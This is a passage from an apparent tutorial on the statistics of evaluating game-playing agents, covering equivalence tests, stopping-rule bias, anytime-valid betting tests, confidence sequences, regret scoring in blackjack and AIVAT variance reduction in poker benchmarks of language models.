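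A probability of about 1.2% is significant at the usual 5% level, so a researcher might have reported that the player had an advantage. But the casino singled him out because he was winning, and called Hannum after his profit had passed a million euros. If 80 customers had bet as he did, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one of them matched his results. The casino let him continue, and a week after his peak he had lost everything. An evaluator who runs many agents and investigates only the worst one is in the same position as the casino, and has to allow for the others.

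### When the test finds no difference

If an agent's average is not far enough below the baseline, the test does not reject the null hypothesis. This does not show that the agent is as good as chance, because a weak test produces the same result for almost any agent. With five episodes of 100 spins, the test would not reject the null hypothesis for about 92% of agents that always make the five-number bet, although all of them are worse than chance.

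A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose an agent bets on red for ten episodes of 100 spins and loses an average of 5.3 units per episode, exactly the expected amount. The 90% interval for its true average loss runs from 0.1 to 10.5 units, so the results are compatible with an agent that loses almost nothing and with one that loses twice as much as the random policy.

To show that the agent is about as good as chance, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the evaluator needs evidence that it is smaller. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the agent is worse than chance by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it is better by the margin or more.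 Both succeed at a 5% false-alarm rate when the whole 90% interval lies within one margin of the baseline.

For an agent that really is equal to an exactly known baseline, 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (σ/margin)² = 8.56 × (σ/margin)².

The second number is larger than the 0.842 in the earlier formula because the average can stray too far in either direction, and each direction is allowed only half of the 20% chance of failure. With a margin of 2.63 units per 100 spins, the gap between the five-number bet and the others, the agent that bets on red would need about 123 episodes. With a margin of one unit, it would need about 850. If the evaluator only wants to rule out that the agent is worse, the first test is enough, and the agent needs 89 episodes instead of 123.

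The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on differences that matter in the game, because no formula can supply it and a wide margin makes almost any agent equivalent to chance. In blackjack, an average player loses about 1.5 points more than an expert, so a margin of 5 points would treat the two as equally good.

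## How stopping rules distort the comparison, and tests that allow for them

The sample-size calculations assumed that the number of rounds and episodes was fixed in advance. In practice, an agent may quit while it is ahead, and an evaluator may end a test as soon as the results look convincing. Neither changes the expected result per unit wagered, but both can make an agent that performs exactly at chance look better or worse than it is.

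### An agent that quits

Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin and stops after its first win or after two rounds, whichever comes first.

| Episode | Probability | Rounds | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Loss, then win | 25% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Two losses | 25% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The win rates in the last column average 0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 62.5%. But the agent plays an average of 1.5 rounds per episode and wins an average of 0.75, which is exactly half.

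The 62.5% comes from giving every episode the same weight, whatever its length, though it looks like skill, especially next to a random player that always plays two rounds and averages 50%. An early win ends the episode at 100%, before any loss can lower it, while an early loss is followed by another round that may make up for it. The doubling system's average return of +57% per session had the same cause.

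Running more episodes makes this mistake more likely. An episode's win rate has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, so by the sample-size formula, an evaluator who runs 68 episodes has an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that this agent is better than chance. If the agent keeps playing until it wins, with no limit on rounds, its average win rate rises to 69%. An agent that stops after its first loss averages 37.5% with the two-round limit and 31% without it, so it seems worse than chance.

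Dividing total wins by total rounds removes nearly all of the bias, though a little remains in small samples. For the coin player, the expected value of this pooled ratio is 56% for two episodes, 51.1% for ten and 50.1% for a hundred. An evaluator who knows the chance of winning a round can remove the remaining bias by subtracting the number of wins expected from an episode's rounds from its actual wins. The coin player's three kinds of episode then score +0.5, 0 and −1, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. In a casino game, the evaluator adds the house edge times the total wagered to each episode's net result, as in the proof that betting rules don't work. The evaluator should calculate the standard error from the variation in these corrected scores between episodes.

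Bankruptcy creates the same bias even when the agent doesn't choose when to stop. Suppose a player starts with one unit and stakes one unit per round on a fair coin, for at most three rounds. Half the episodes end in bankruptcy after one round, with a win rate of zero. The other half last all three rounds, with an average win rate of two thirds. The average across episodes is one third, although the player wins half of all rounds. It is too low because bankruptcy cuts losing episodes short, and each short episode counts as much as a long one.

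A limit on rounds doesn't cause bias by itself, since every episode has the same length if nothing else ends the play. Bias arises when an evaluator discards the episodes that reach the limit before the agent chooses to stop. For the player who stops after the first win, this removes the episodes with two losses and leaves a pooled win rate of 75%. Pooling therefore helps only if the evaluator also keeps the unfinished episodes. Time limits and spending limits can cause the same bias if losing episodes take longer than winning ones.

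Pooling also assumes the chance of winning is the same in every round. If a game gets harder over time, an agent that quits early has played only the easier rounds, so the evaluator should compare it with a random policy that plays the same rounds.

### An evaluator who stops at the first significant result

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, compare researchers who collect data until a result becomes significant with gamblers who stop when they are ahead. Statisticians have warned against this practice since at least 1940, when William Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception. It remains common. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted that they had checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The researcher who led a well-known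 study on "power posing" later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had tested about 25 people, then 10, 7 and 5 more, checking the effect along the way, which she recalled had seemed at the time like a way to save money.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied in 1969 how much repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate. With normally distributed results, an evaluator who checks at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first result significant at 5% in a two-sided test, raises a false alarm about 14% of the time. Five independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The rate is lower for repeated checks because each one includes all the data from the previous ones, so their results tend to agree.

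The false-positive rate keeps rising with more looks at the data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson found that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example where a website tests for significance after every observation, and the rate reaches 26.1%.

An evaluator who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually. If the evaluator checks the results after 100 games, 10,000 games, a million games and so on, 99% of the games are new each time, so each result hardly depends on the previous one and has a 5% chance of being significant. After 14 checks, a false alarm is more likely than not. The probability rises slowly because each check needs a hundred times as many games as the last. No fixed threshold can prevent a false alarm, because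 even though the average settles down, its distance from the expected value, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any threshold.

An evaluator who plans the looks in advance can compensate with a stricter threshold. McPherson calculated that testing at the 1.07% level on each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This requires a gap of 2.55 standard errors at each look instead of 1.96. The correction no longer works if the evaluator adds an eleventh look because the tenth was disappointing.

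### Betting against the null hypothesis

The mathematics that explains why gamblers can't expect to profit from a fair game also gives the evaluator a test without this weakness. The evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each game. Each bet must have no positive expected profit if the null hypothesis is true, and must never risk more than the current capital. If the null hypothesis is true, the evaluator is in the same position as a gambler at a fair or unfavorable table. By the optional stopping theorem, the expected final capital is then at most 1, whatever the bets and whenever the evaluator stops.

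Suppose the evaluator stops when the capital reaches 20, or after N games at the latest, and let P be the probability of reaching 20 in that time. The final capital is at least 20 with probability P and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least 20P. Since the expected value can't exceed 1,

20P ≤ 1, so P ≤ 5%.

The argument works for every N, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. In general, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by c is at most 1/c, a result called *Ville's inequality*. Ramdas and colleagues note that Jean Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because it limits the chance that a gambler who starts with one unit will win a casino's entire capital.

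An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if they check the capital after every game. A test is *anytime-valid* if the limit on its false-alarm rate holds no matter how the evaluator decides when to stop.

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes the final capital, which it calls an *e-value*, as the payoff of a ticket that costs one dollar and returns at most a dollar on average if the null hypothesis is true. Payoffs from successive experiments multiply, because the evaluator can reinvest everything in the next ticket. In the paper's example, a first experiment turns $1 into $18, short of the $20 needed to reject the null hypothesis. Another research group can start from $18, so its own data only have to multiply the capital by 1.11 to reach the threshold. The results of two ordinary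 tests are harder to combine if the second was run only because the first looked promising.

This kind of continuation is justified because every new bet must also be fair under the null hypothesis, whatever experiment it concerns. Ville's inequality alone doesn't justify it, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out. The inequality covers a single sequence of bets under given probabilities and doesn't allow for a researcher redesigning the later experiment.

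### Does the agent win at least half its games?

Take as the null hypothesis that an agent wins at least half its games. After each game, the evaluator multiplies the capital by 0.8 if the agent won and by 1.2 if it lost. If the agent wins with probability p, the average multiplier is

0.8p + 1.2(1 − p) = 1.2 − 0.4p,

which is at most 1 whenever p is at least one half. The evaluator declares the agent worse than chance once the capital reaches 20.

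Each multiplier is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An agent that wins 40% of its games is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely to win a game as one that wins 50%, and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely to lose. The capital is therefore a likelihood ratio, the probability of the whole record for an agent with a 40% win rate divided by its probability for one with a 50% win rate.

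Since the multipliers combine by multiplication, the capital's typical growth depends on their average logarithm. For an agent that really wins 40% of its games, this is

0.4 × ln 0.8 + 0.6 × ln 1.2 = 0.0201 per game.

The log of the capital has to grow by ln 20 = 3.00, so the test takes about 150 games on average (3.00/0.0201). A fixed-size test with 80% power takes about 153.

The two figures are less similar than they look because the length of the betting test varies greatly. By a normal approximation, the test rejects the null hypothesis within 153 games in a little under two thirds of cases, and within about 220 games in 80%. However, the evaluator never has to stop with an inconclusive result, because this agent's capital will eventually reach 20.

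The threshold is also stricter at any given moment. After 150 games, the capital is 20 or more only if the agent has lost at least 90, while a one-sided test planned for 150 games needs only 86 losses. If the agent loses every game from the start, the capital takes 17 games to reach 20. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (Bon, 2024) lists this need for more extreme data among the properties of e-values. Grünwald and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed data and a two-sided test, a well-chosen e-value reaches 20 at about 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary test.

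The test also allows for an agent that quits if the evaluator updates the capital after every round and carries it over between episodes. To test whether the coin player who stops after a first win is *better* than chance, the evaluator multiplies the capital by 1.2 after each win and by 0.8 after each loss. An episode therefore multiplies the capital by 1.2 if the player wins at once, by 0.96 after a loss and then a win, and by 0.64 after two losses. The probability-weighted average of these is exactly 1, so quitting doesn't create false evidence of skill.

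Each bet must be fair given everything that has already happened. Bets within an episode can break this rule if the agent picks a good or a bad plan at the start and follows it throughout. After a few early losses, the evaluator can tell that the plan is bad, so further bets against the agent in that episode have a positive expected profit, even if the agent performs at chance level on average across episodes. For such an agent, the evaluator should place one bet per episode, based on the score of the whole episode.

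### What happens when the evaluator bets badly

A badly chosen bet can make the test almost useless, though it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. The table gives the average number of games needed to reach 20 with three bets, calculated from the growth of the logarithm as above. The last column gives the number of games needed for a one-sided test with 80% power if the evaluator knows the agent's win rate when planning it.

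| Agent's true win rate | Bet 0.9 / 1.1 | Bet 0.8 / 1.2 | Bet 0.6 / 1.4 | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 600 | no growth | shrinks | 616 |
| 40% | 200 | 150 | shrinks | 153 |
| 30% | 85 | 49 | 36 | 37 |
| 20% | 54 | 30 | 18 | 15 |

The middle bet suits an agent that wins 40% of its games and also works well against weaker ones. Against an agent that wins 45%, the capital's typical growth is practically zero. About half of tests would reach 20 by luck within a little over 500 games, but nearly one in five would still be undecided after 5,000. Against an agent that wins 48%, which is still worse than chance, the capital tends to shrink, and only about 15% of tests would ever reach 20.

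Betting too much is also harmful, because lost bets compound. An evaluator who stakes everything on the agent losing each game doubles the capital when the agent loses and has nothing left when it wins. If the agent wins 40% of its games, the capital has an 8% chance of reaching 20, which takes five losses in a row at the start. In the other 92% of runs, the capital falls to zero and later evidence can't raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call this strategy "betting the farm".

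An evaluator who doesn't know how weak the agent is can divide the starting capital among several bets. With a third on each bet in the table, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis once the three amounts add up to 20. At worst, a single bet has to multiply its share by 60, which takes about 200 games instead of 150 for an agent with a 40% win rate. The evaluator may also adjust the bet to the results so far, as long as each bet is set before its game starts. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the observed win rate for this, because after a few losses and no wins the estimate would be zero and the evaluator would stake everything on the next game.

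Glenn Shafer argues that statisticians should report the capital without turning it into a verdict. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), he suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. People know that a bet can succeed by luck, so the remaining uncertainty is harder to overlook than with an ordinary significance test. In his account, low capital is not necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis, because the bet may have been aimed at the wrong alternative.

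Shafer also proposes calculating an *implied target* before the experiment, which is the score a bet would typically achieve if the alternative it is aimed at were true. For 20 games with the 0.8 / 1.2 bet, the target is e^(20 × 0.0201), or about 1.5. So a run this short would typically produce very little evidence even against an agent that wins only 40% of its games.

One of his examples resembles the tests with five episodes that had a power of 8%. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 and an expected value of 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative, and the observed value is 30. This would count as overwhelming evidence in an ordinary test, since chance would produce a value that high only about once in 740 times. But a value of 30 is almost as unlikely under the alternative. The corresponding bet multiplies the money by only 1.34. The implied target was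 1.005.

The betting account also covers an evaluator who tests many agents. If the evaluator bets 1 unit against each of 20 agents, loses 19 of the bets and turns the last unit into 20, the evaluator breaks even. For a single winning bet to increase the total capital twentyfold, it would have to turn 1 unit into 400, which is the threshold that the Bonferroni correction gives. Smaller gains on the other agents also add to the total, but the Bonferroni correction does not count them.

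### Payoffs other than wins and losses

The same method works for any payoff with known upper and lower limits. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, rescale the payoff X to lie between 0 and 1 and test whether its expected value is m by multiplying the capital in each round by

1 + λ × (X − m).

The evaluator chooses λ before each round, within limits that keep the capital from going negative. With m = 0.5 and λ = −0.4, a win multiplies the capital by 0.8 and a loss multiplies it by 1.2.

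The limits on λ protect the evaluator against rare prizes. The fixed-size test failed on the slot machine with a jackpot of 100,000 times the stake. An evaluator who bets that this machine's payback is below its true value of 94.5% loses money when it pays out, so each bet must be small enough to survive a jackpot. If no jackpot has come up after 48,000 pulls, even the largest permitted bets would typically have raised the capital only from 1 to about 1.06. The test remains valid because the limits allow for the jackpot before anyone has seen one, but the evaluator must know the largest possible prize to set them.

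### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks the interval after every round will eventually see it exclude the true value, just as repeated tests eventually raise a false alarm. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval.

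Betting tests are one way to construct such a sequence. The evaluator bets against every possible expected value at once, starting with a separate capital of 1 for each, and after each round keeps the values whose capital has never reached 20. The true value is excluded only if the capital betting against it ever reaches 20, which has a probability of at most 5%.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, also give a formula that needs no betting. For results that vary no more widely than those of one-unit bets on red, the 95% interval after t rounds is the average result plus or minus

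1.7 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/0.05)) / t).

The term ln ln(2t) widens the interval so that the evaluator can check the results any number of times. The term grows so slowly that the interval still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t.

| Spins on red | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 19.6 | ± 39.9 |
| 10,000 | ± 2.0 | ± 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | ± 0.20 | ± 0.43 |

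These intervals are slightly more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones. With a more elaborate calculation, Howard and colleagues keep the width below twice the ordinary one across sample sizes that span a factor of 100,000. An interval twice as wide needs about four times as many rounds for the same precision, so an evaluator who will certainly look at the results only once should use the ordinary interval.

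### Robots and language models

Robotics researchers have a strong reason to stop early, since each trial takes human effort and they can often run only 10 to 60 per policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated comparisons between equally good policies, in which repeating a standard fixed-size test after every trial raised the false-alarm rate above the intended 5%. The paper's method, STEP, requires the evaluator to set a maximum number of trials, then calculates which results justify stopping at each earlier point.

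Experiments on real robots compared STEP with another sequential method and an anytime-valid test. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. All three methods would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each policy. In two comparisons on a task of putting a carrot on a plate, the observed gaps were 9 and 8 percentage points, and no method detected a difference after 100 trials of each policy. The fixed-size formula suggests that detecting a 9-point gap would take about 350 trials of each.

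The results also show that a test designed for a firm maximum number of trials can detect small gaps sooner than one that lets the evaluator continue indefinitely. In a simulated task with success rates of 40.0% and 56.4%, STEP, which is designed for such a maximum, needed 131 trials of each policy, while the anytime-valid test needed 192. For a harder comparison, between success rates of 0% and 3%, they needed 225 and 329. In the towel task, where the gap was large, the two methods stopped after almost the same number of trials.

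A later anytime-valid test, N-SCORE, can compare an agent with a random policy whose expected score is unknown. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, run the two policies in pairs of trials, with each score between 0 and 1. To test whether an agent is worse than random play, the evaluator would multiply the capital after each pair by

1 + ξ × (random policy's score − agent's score),

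with ξ between 0 and 1 and chosen from the earlier pairs. When random episodes are cheap, the evaluator can use the average of a hundred of them in each pair, which removes most of the baseline's noise without affecting the test's validity.

N-SCORE accepts partial credit, so it can distinguish a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, although both have a success rate of zero. On data from more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in simulation, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that count only success or failure.

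*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The method uses earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative and asks those more often. To keep the estimate of overall accuracy unbiased, it weights each answer in inverse proportion to the chance of asking its question. The answer to a rarely asked question therefore has a large effect, like a jackpot, which forces the evaluator to make smaller bets. This is one reason choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes gave narrower intervals than the paper's more elaborate selection rules.

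*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies these methods to audits, using e-values to test for groups of cases on which a system performs badly. The auditor does not have to specify the groups or the sampling plan in advance, and can follow up a suspicious group as soon as it appears, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

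## Measuring decisions instead of outcomes

An evaluator needs about 50,000 spins to detect from the losses alone that an agent always makes the five-number bet at roulette, but can see this immediately by looking at the bets. To measure the effect of the agent's choices, the evaluator can score each bet by its exact expected value, which is −3/38 of a unit for the five-number bet and −2/38 for any other. The average score estimates the same expected loss as the average result, but is not affected by where the ball lands.

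The reduction in sample size is even larger when an agent favors a bad bet but doesn't always make it. Suppose a random policy picks red, black or the five-number bet with equal probability, while an agent picks the five-number bet half the time. The agent's expected loss per unit bet is higher by (1/2 − 1/3)/38, or 0.44 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, detecting that gap from results takes about 1.06 million spins, because luck gives each result a standard deviation of 1.8 units. Scoring each bet by its expected value reduces this to about 56 bets, because the agent's scores take only two values, 1/38 of a unit apart, and have a standard deviation of 1/76.

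### Exact scores in blackjack

In blackjack, the value of a choice depends on what may happen afterwards, so the evaluator must work backwards from the end of the hand. Song did this for the endless supply of cards described earlier, in which each draw has a 4/13 probability of being a ten-valued card and a 1/13 probability of being each other rank. The solver covers 4,600 *decision cells*, each a combination of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, whether an ace counts as 11, and which options to double or split remain.

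The solver first calculates the probability of each final total the dealer can reach. The value of standing on a total x is the probability that the dealer finishes lower or goes over 21, minus the probability that the dealer finishes higher. The value of hitting averages over the next card c:

hit(x) = Σ p(c) × V(x + c),

where V is −1 if the new total is over 21, and otherwise the larger of the values of standing and hitting at that total. The formulas for doubling and splitting build on these two. Solving all 4,600 cells takes less than a tenth of a second.

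Take a player with a ten and a king against a dealer who shows a ten and doesn't have blackjack. The dealer finishes below 20 or over 21 with probability 59.2% and reaches 21 with probability 3.7%, so standing is worth 0.555 units. If the player hits, every card except an ace loses the hand. An ace makes 21, which is worth 0.963 units, so hitting is worth

12/13 × (−1) + 1/13 × 0.963 = −0.849 units.

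The *regret* of a choice is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the one made. Hitting this 20 has a regret of 1.40 units, even if the player draws the ace and wins. With a total of 16 against the same ten, hitting is worth −0.5398 units and standing −0.5404, so standing has a regret of only 0.0006 units.

Each regret assumes perfect play from then on, and any later mistake in the hand adds its own regret. The expected sum of the regrets in a hand therefore equals the player's shortfall against the best policy, and the evaluator can average this sum over the hands played. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a similar method that Wolfe used for blackjack in 2002, which compared each of a player's choices with a precomputed strategy.

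Song used the solver to check three programs that learned blackjack by playing it. The best of them used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely if it has led to better results than usual. After a million hands, its choice matched the best action in only 46.4% of cells, and its expected loss was 4.7% of the opening stake, compared with 0.16% for the best policy. Its average result had levelled off long before, so someone watching only that average could have thought it had nearly finished learning.

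The match rate is a poor substitute for regret because it counts a harmless error on 16 the same as hitting a 20. It also gives every cell equal weight, including those that a player reaches only after splitting several times. REINFORCE's regret averaged 0.257 units across all cells, but it lost only 0.045 units more per hand than the best policy, so its worst mistakes must have been mostly in cells that rarely come up. The other two programs matched the best action in 38.6% and 39.5% of cells and lost 42% and 33% of the opening stake, similar to the losses of the random blackjack players described earlier. A match rate needs a random baseline, like any other score, because most decisions offer two to four legal actions and guessing would match the best one between a quarter and half of the time.

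Song also compared four sets of rules by simulating 100,000 hands under each, using the best policy for those rules.

| Change to the rules | Simulated change in expected result (points per opening stake) |
|---|---|
| Dealer hits a 17 that contains an ace counted as 11 | −0.22 |
| Player may surrender | +0.08 |
| No doubling after a split | −0.14 |

With a standard deviation of about 1.13 units per hand, each simulated average has a standard error of 0.36 points, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.51 points. All three changes are less than half the standard error of the difference. The simulation of the original rules was off by 0.32 points. Song takes the close agreement with published figures as confirmation that the rules are correct, but unless the runs shared the same cards, that agreement is mostly luck. Detecting even the largest of the three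 changes with independent cards would take about four million hands under each set of rules. Song had already solved all four games exactly and could have calculated each change without simulation by subtracting one exact value from another.

### Subtracting the luck of the cards

In poker, the value of a choice depends on how the opponent will respond, and nobody knows a human opponent's policy exactly. But the evaluator knows the probabilities of the cards. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues showed how to use these probabilities to remove part of the luck from the results without knowing how the opponent plays.

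One example from Zinkevich and colleagues is a hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds the six and five of hearts. Alice raises before any shared cards appear, and Bob calls. The first three shared cards are two more sixes and a three, and Bob wins a large pot. Alice lost money because of an unlucky deal, but they argue that she played better than Bob, because she bet when she was ahead and lost less on the last card than most players would have.

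To put a number on that luck, the evaluator needs a *value function*, a rough estimate of the player's final result from any position. At each random event, the evaluator adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = Σ p(a) × v(a) − v(A).

Here a ranges over the possible events, p(a) is the known probability of a, and v(a) is the estimated final result after a. A is the event that happened. The sum is therefore the estimate just before the event, and the correction removes the change in the estimate that the event caused.

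Suppose a card that helps the player comes with probability 0.2. The value function predicts a profit of 10 units if it comes and a loss of 2 if it doesn't, so the average prediction is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. If the card comes, the correction is 0.4 − 10 = −9.6. Otherwise it is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. On average the correction is 0.2 × (−9.6) + 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

The correction would also average zero if the value function were wrong. If the function had the card's effect backwards, predicting a loss of 10 with the card and a profit of 2 without it, the corrections would be +9.6 and −2.4, which again average to zero. In general, the expected value of v(A) is by definition Σ p(a) × v(a), so the two parts of the correction cancel on average whatever numbers v contains. A bad value function makes the result less precise, because its corrections add luck instead of removing it, but it doesn't favor either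 player.

The proof requires the evaluator to fix the value function before seeing the hand it corrects. An evaluator who chose the function after seeing the card could make every correction positive. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) for evidence that tuning the value function afterwards can make a chance result look significant. The evaluator may still improve the function during a test, as long as each hand affects only the corrections for later hands.

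Zinkevich and colleagues tested a value function based on an expert's betting rules. In a match between a human expert and a poker program, the corrections reduced the standard deviation per hand from 5.5 small bets to 2.0. Ruling out an even match took about 800 hands using the expert's actual winnings and about 100 using the corrected results.

Writing such a value function takes expert knowledge of the game. Davidson and colleagues proposed using any existing program that can play it. The program plays against itself with the same cards as the agent, and its result Y shows how favorable those cards were. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, Y averages zero if each seat is equally likely. The evaluator subtracts c × Y from the agent's result X. The variance of X − cY is

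Var(X) − 2c × Cov(X, Y) + c² × Var(Y),

which is smallest when c = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y). It then equals Var(X) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. In three-player poker with fixed bet sizes, this method reduced the standard error by 22% to 50%, so the same precision took between 61% and 25% as many hands. With unlimited bets and two players, the reduction was never more than 19%, and in some matches it was below 1%.

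### AIVAT and the poker results

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, also removes luck that comes from the players. Good poker players randomize, sometimes bluffing and sometimes folding with the same cards. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) treats the choices of a player whose policy is known as chance events, like cards dealt from a deck. In the correction formula, p(a) is then the probability that the policy takes action a, and A is the action it took. The method does not correct for an unknown opponent's choices, so luck from those choices remains in the result.

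AIVAT also gets more information from each hand by averaging over the private cards that the player whose strategy is known might have held. If that player would have bet the same way with other cards, the evaluator can calculate how the hand would have ended with each of them and weight those results by their probabilities.

Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to a match between the poker program DeepStack and 33 professionals, who played 44,852 hands. In the raw results, DeepStack led by 49 *big blinds* per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 22. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes. With AIVAT, the lead was still 49, but the margin fell to 4. Burch and colleagues say the method needs 44 times fewer hands to reach the same conclusion, although these two margins imply a factor of about 30.

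The corrections mattered most for individual players. One professional finished 9 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of DeepStack, but with a margin of error of 75. After correction, DeepStack was ahead by 41, with a margin of error of 14.

DeepStack also played 28 matches that each lasted until one player had lost all their chips, and it won 14. For the value function, Burch and colleagues used DeepStack's share of the chips as its estimated chance of winning. The corrected estimate of its win rate was 59%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so DeepStack had played better than its opponents but had been unlucky. Getting the same margin from wins and losses alone would take about 3,000 matches.

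AIVAT requires a known policy for only one player, which can be the opponent. It can therefore be used to evaluate language models, whose action probabilities are usually unknown. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a superhuman poker program with a known policy and corrected for the program's cards and choices. Each model played 5,000 hands. The table also includes three simple reference players and a random policy.

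| Player | Raw result (big blinds per 100 hands) | Corrected result | Standard error of the corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Always folds or checks | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −269.3 | −241.0 | 13.4 |
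| Random action | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Always bets everything | −332.4 | −380.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead of the program in chips, but the corrected results show that both lost to it by more than four standard errors. Such a reversal is unremarkable because raw results vary so much. The margins in the DeepStack match imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, so a raw result over 5,000 hands has a standard error of about 34 big blinds per 100 hands.

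In the corrected results, the player that always bets everything loses 96 big blinds per 100 hands more than the random policy. That gap is more than six standard errors, so the player is clearly worse than chance. In the raw results, the gap is only 31 big blinds per 100 hands, which could easily be luck. GPT-4 plays far better than chance but loses twice as much as a player that always folds, the closest a poker player can come to doing nothing.

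These savings matter because models are expensive to run. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker with written strategy guidance, estimates that raw results would need 150,000 hands to be as precise as its corrected results, which would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model.

Li and colleagues combined AIVAT with confidence sequences, so that the evaluator can also stop early. In 15 runs with language models, totaling 71,439 hands, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With a confidence sequence that relies on a large-sample approximation, raw results needed 74 times as many hands as corrected results to reach a margin of one big blind per hand. But the approximation was poor for such short runs. In simulations with no real difference, about 12% of the corrected series produced a false alarm,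 instead of the intended 5%.

An exact confidence sequence avoids these false alarms but loses most of the saving in hands. With this method, raw results needed only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected results. As in the test on the slot machine with a jackpot, the exact method limits its bets according to the largest possible payoff. A player in these poker games can win or lose 200 big blinds in one hand, so the interval stays wide even if the corrected results hardly vary. The factor of 1.37 is only illustrative, because Li and colleagues had no proof that a corrected result always stays within 200 big blinds.

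### A poker league without corrections

In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) ran a league without any such corrections. Six language models played 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands each, so every model played 5,000 hands. The report ranks them by big blinds won per 100 hands and gives no standard errors.

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | Share of hands won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +143 | 54.3% |
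| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +90 | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +87 | 38.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | +40 | 61.2% |
| Mistral Large | −42 | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | −318 | 63.9% |

If the standard deviation per hand was 24 big blinds, as in the DeepStack match, each model's result has a standard error of about 34. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 53, slightly more than √2 times as large, because one model's gain in their own match was the other's loss. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about one standard error and Grok 4.1 by about two. Neither lead is significant after correction for 15 pairwise comparisons, so the results don't support Ohanian's description of GPT-5.2 as the "clear winner". DeepSeek's last place is much more secure. It finished five standard errors behind Mistral, although it won the largest share of hands.

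The true standard errors are uncertain. Players began with 100 big blinds, half as many as in the DeepStack match, but chips carried over between hands and players went broke 368 times. Ohanian recommends 5,000 to 10,000 hands per match in future. Even with 10,000 hands, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 17.

### Giving the agent and the baseline the same luck

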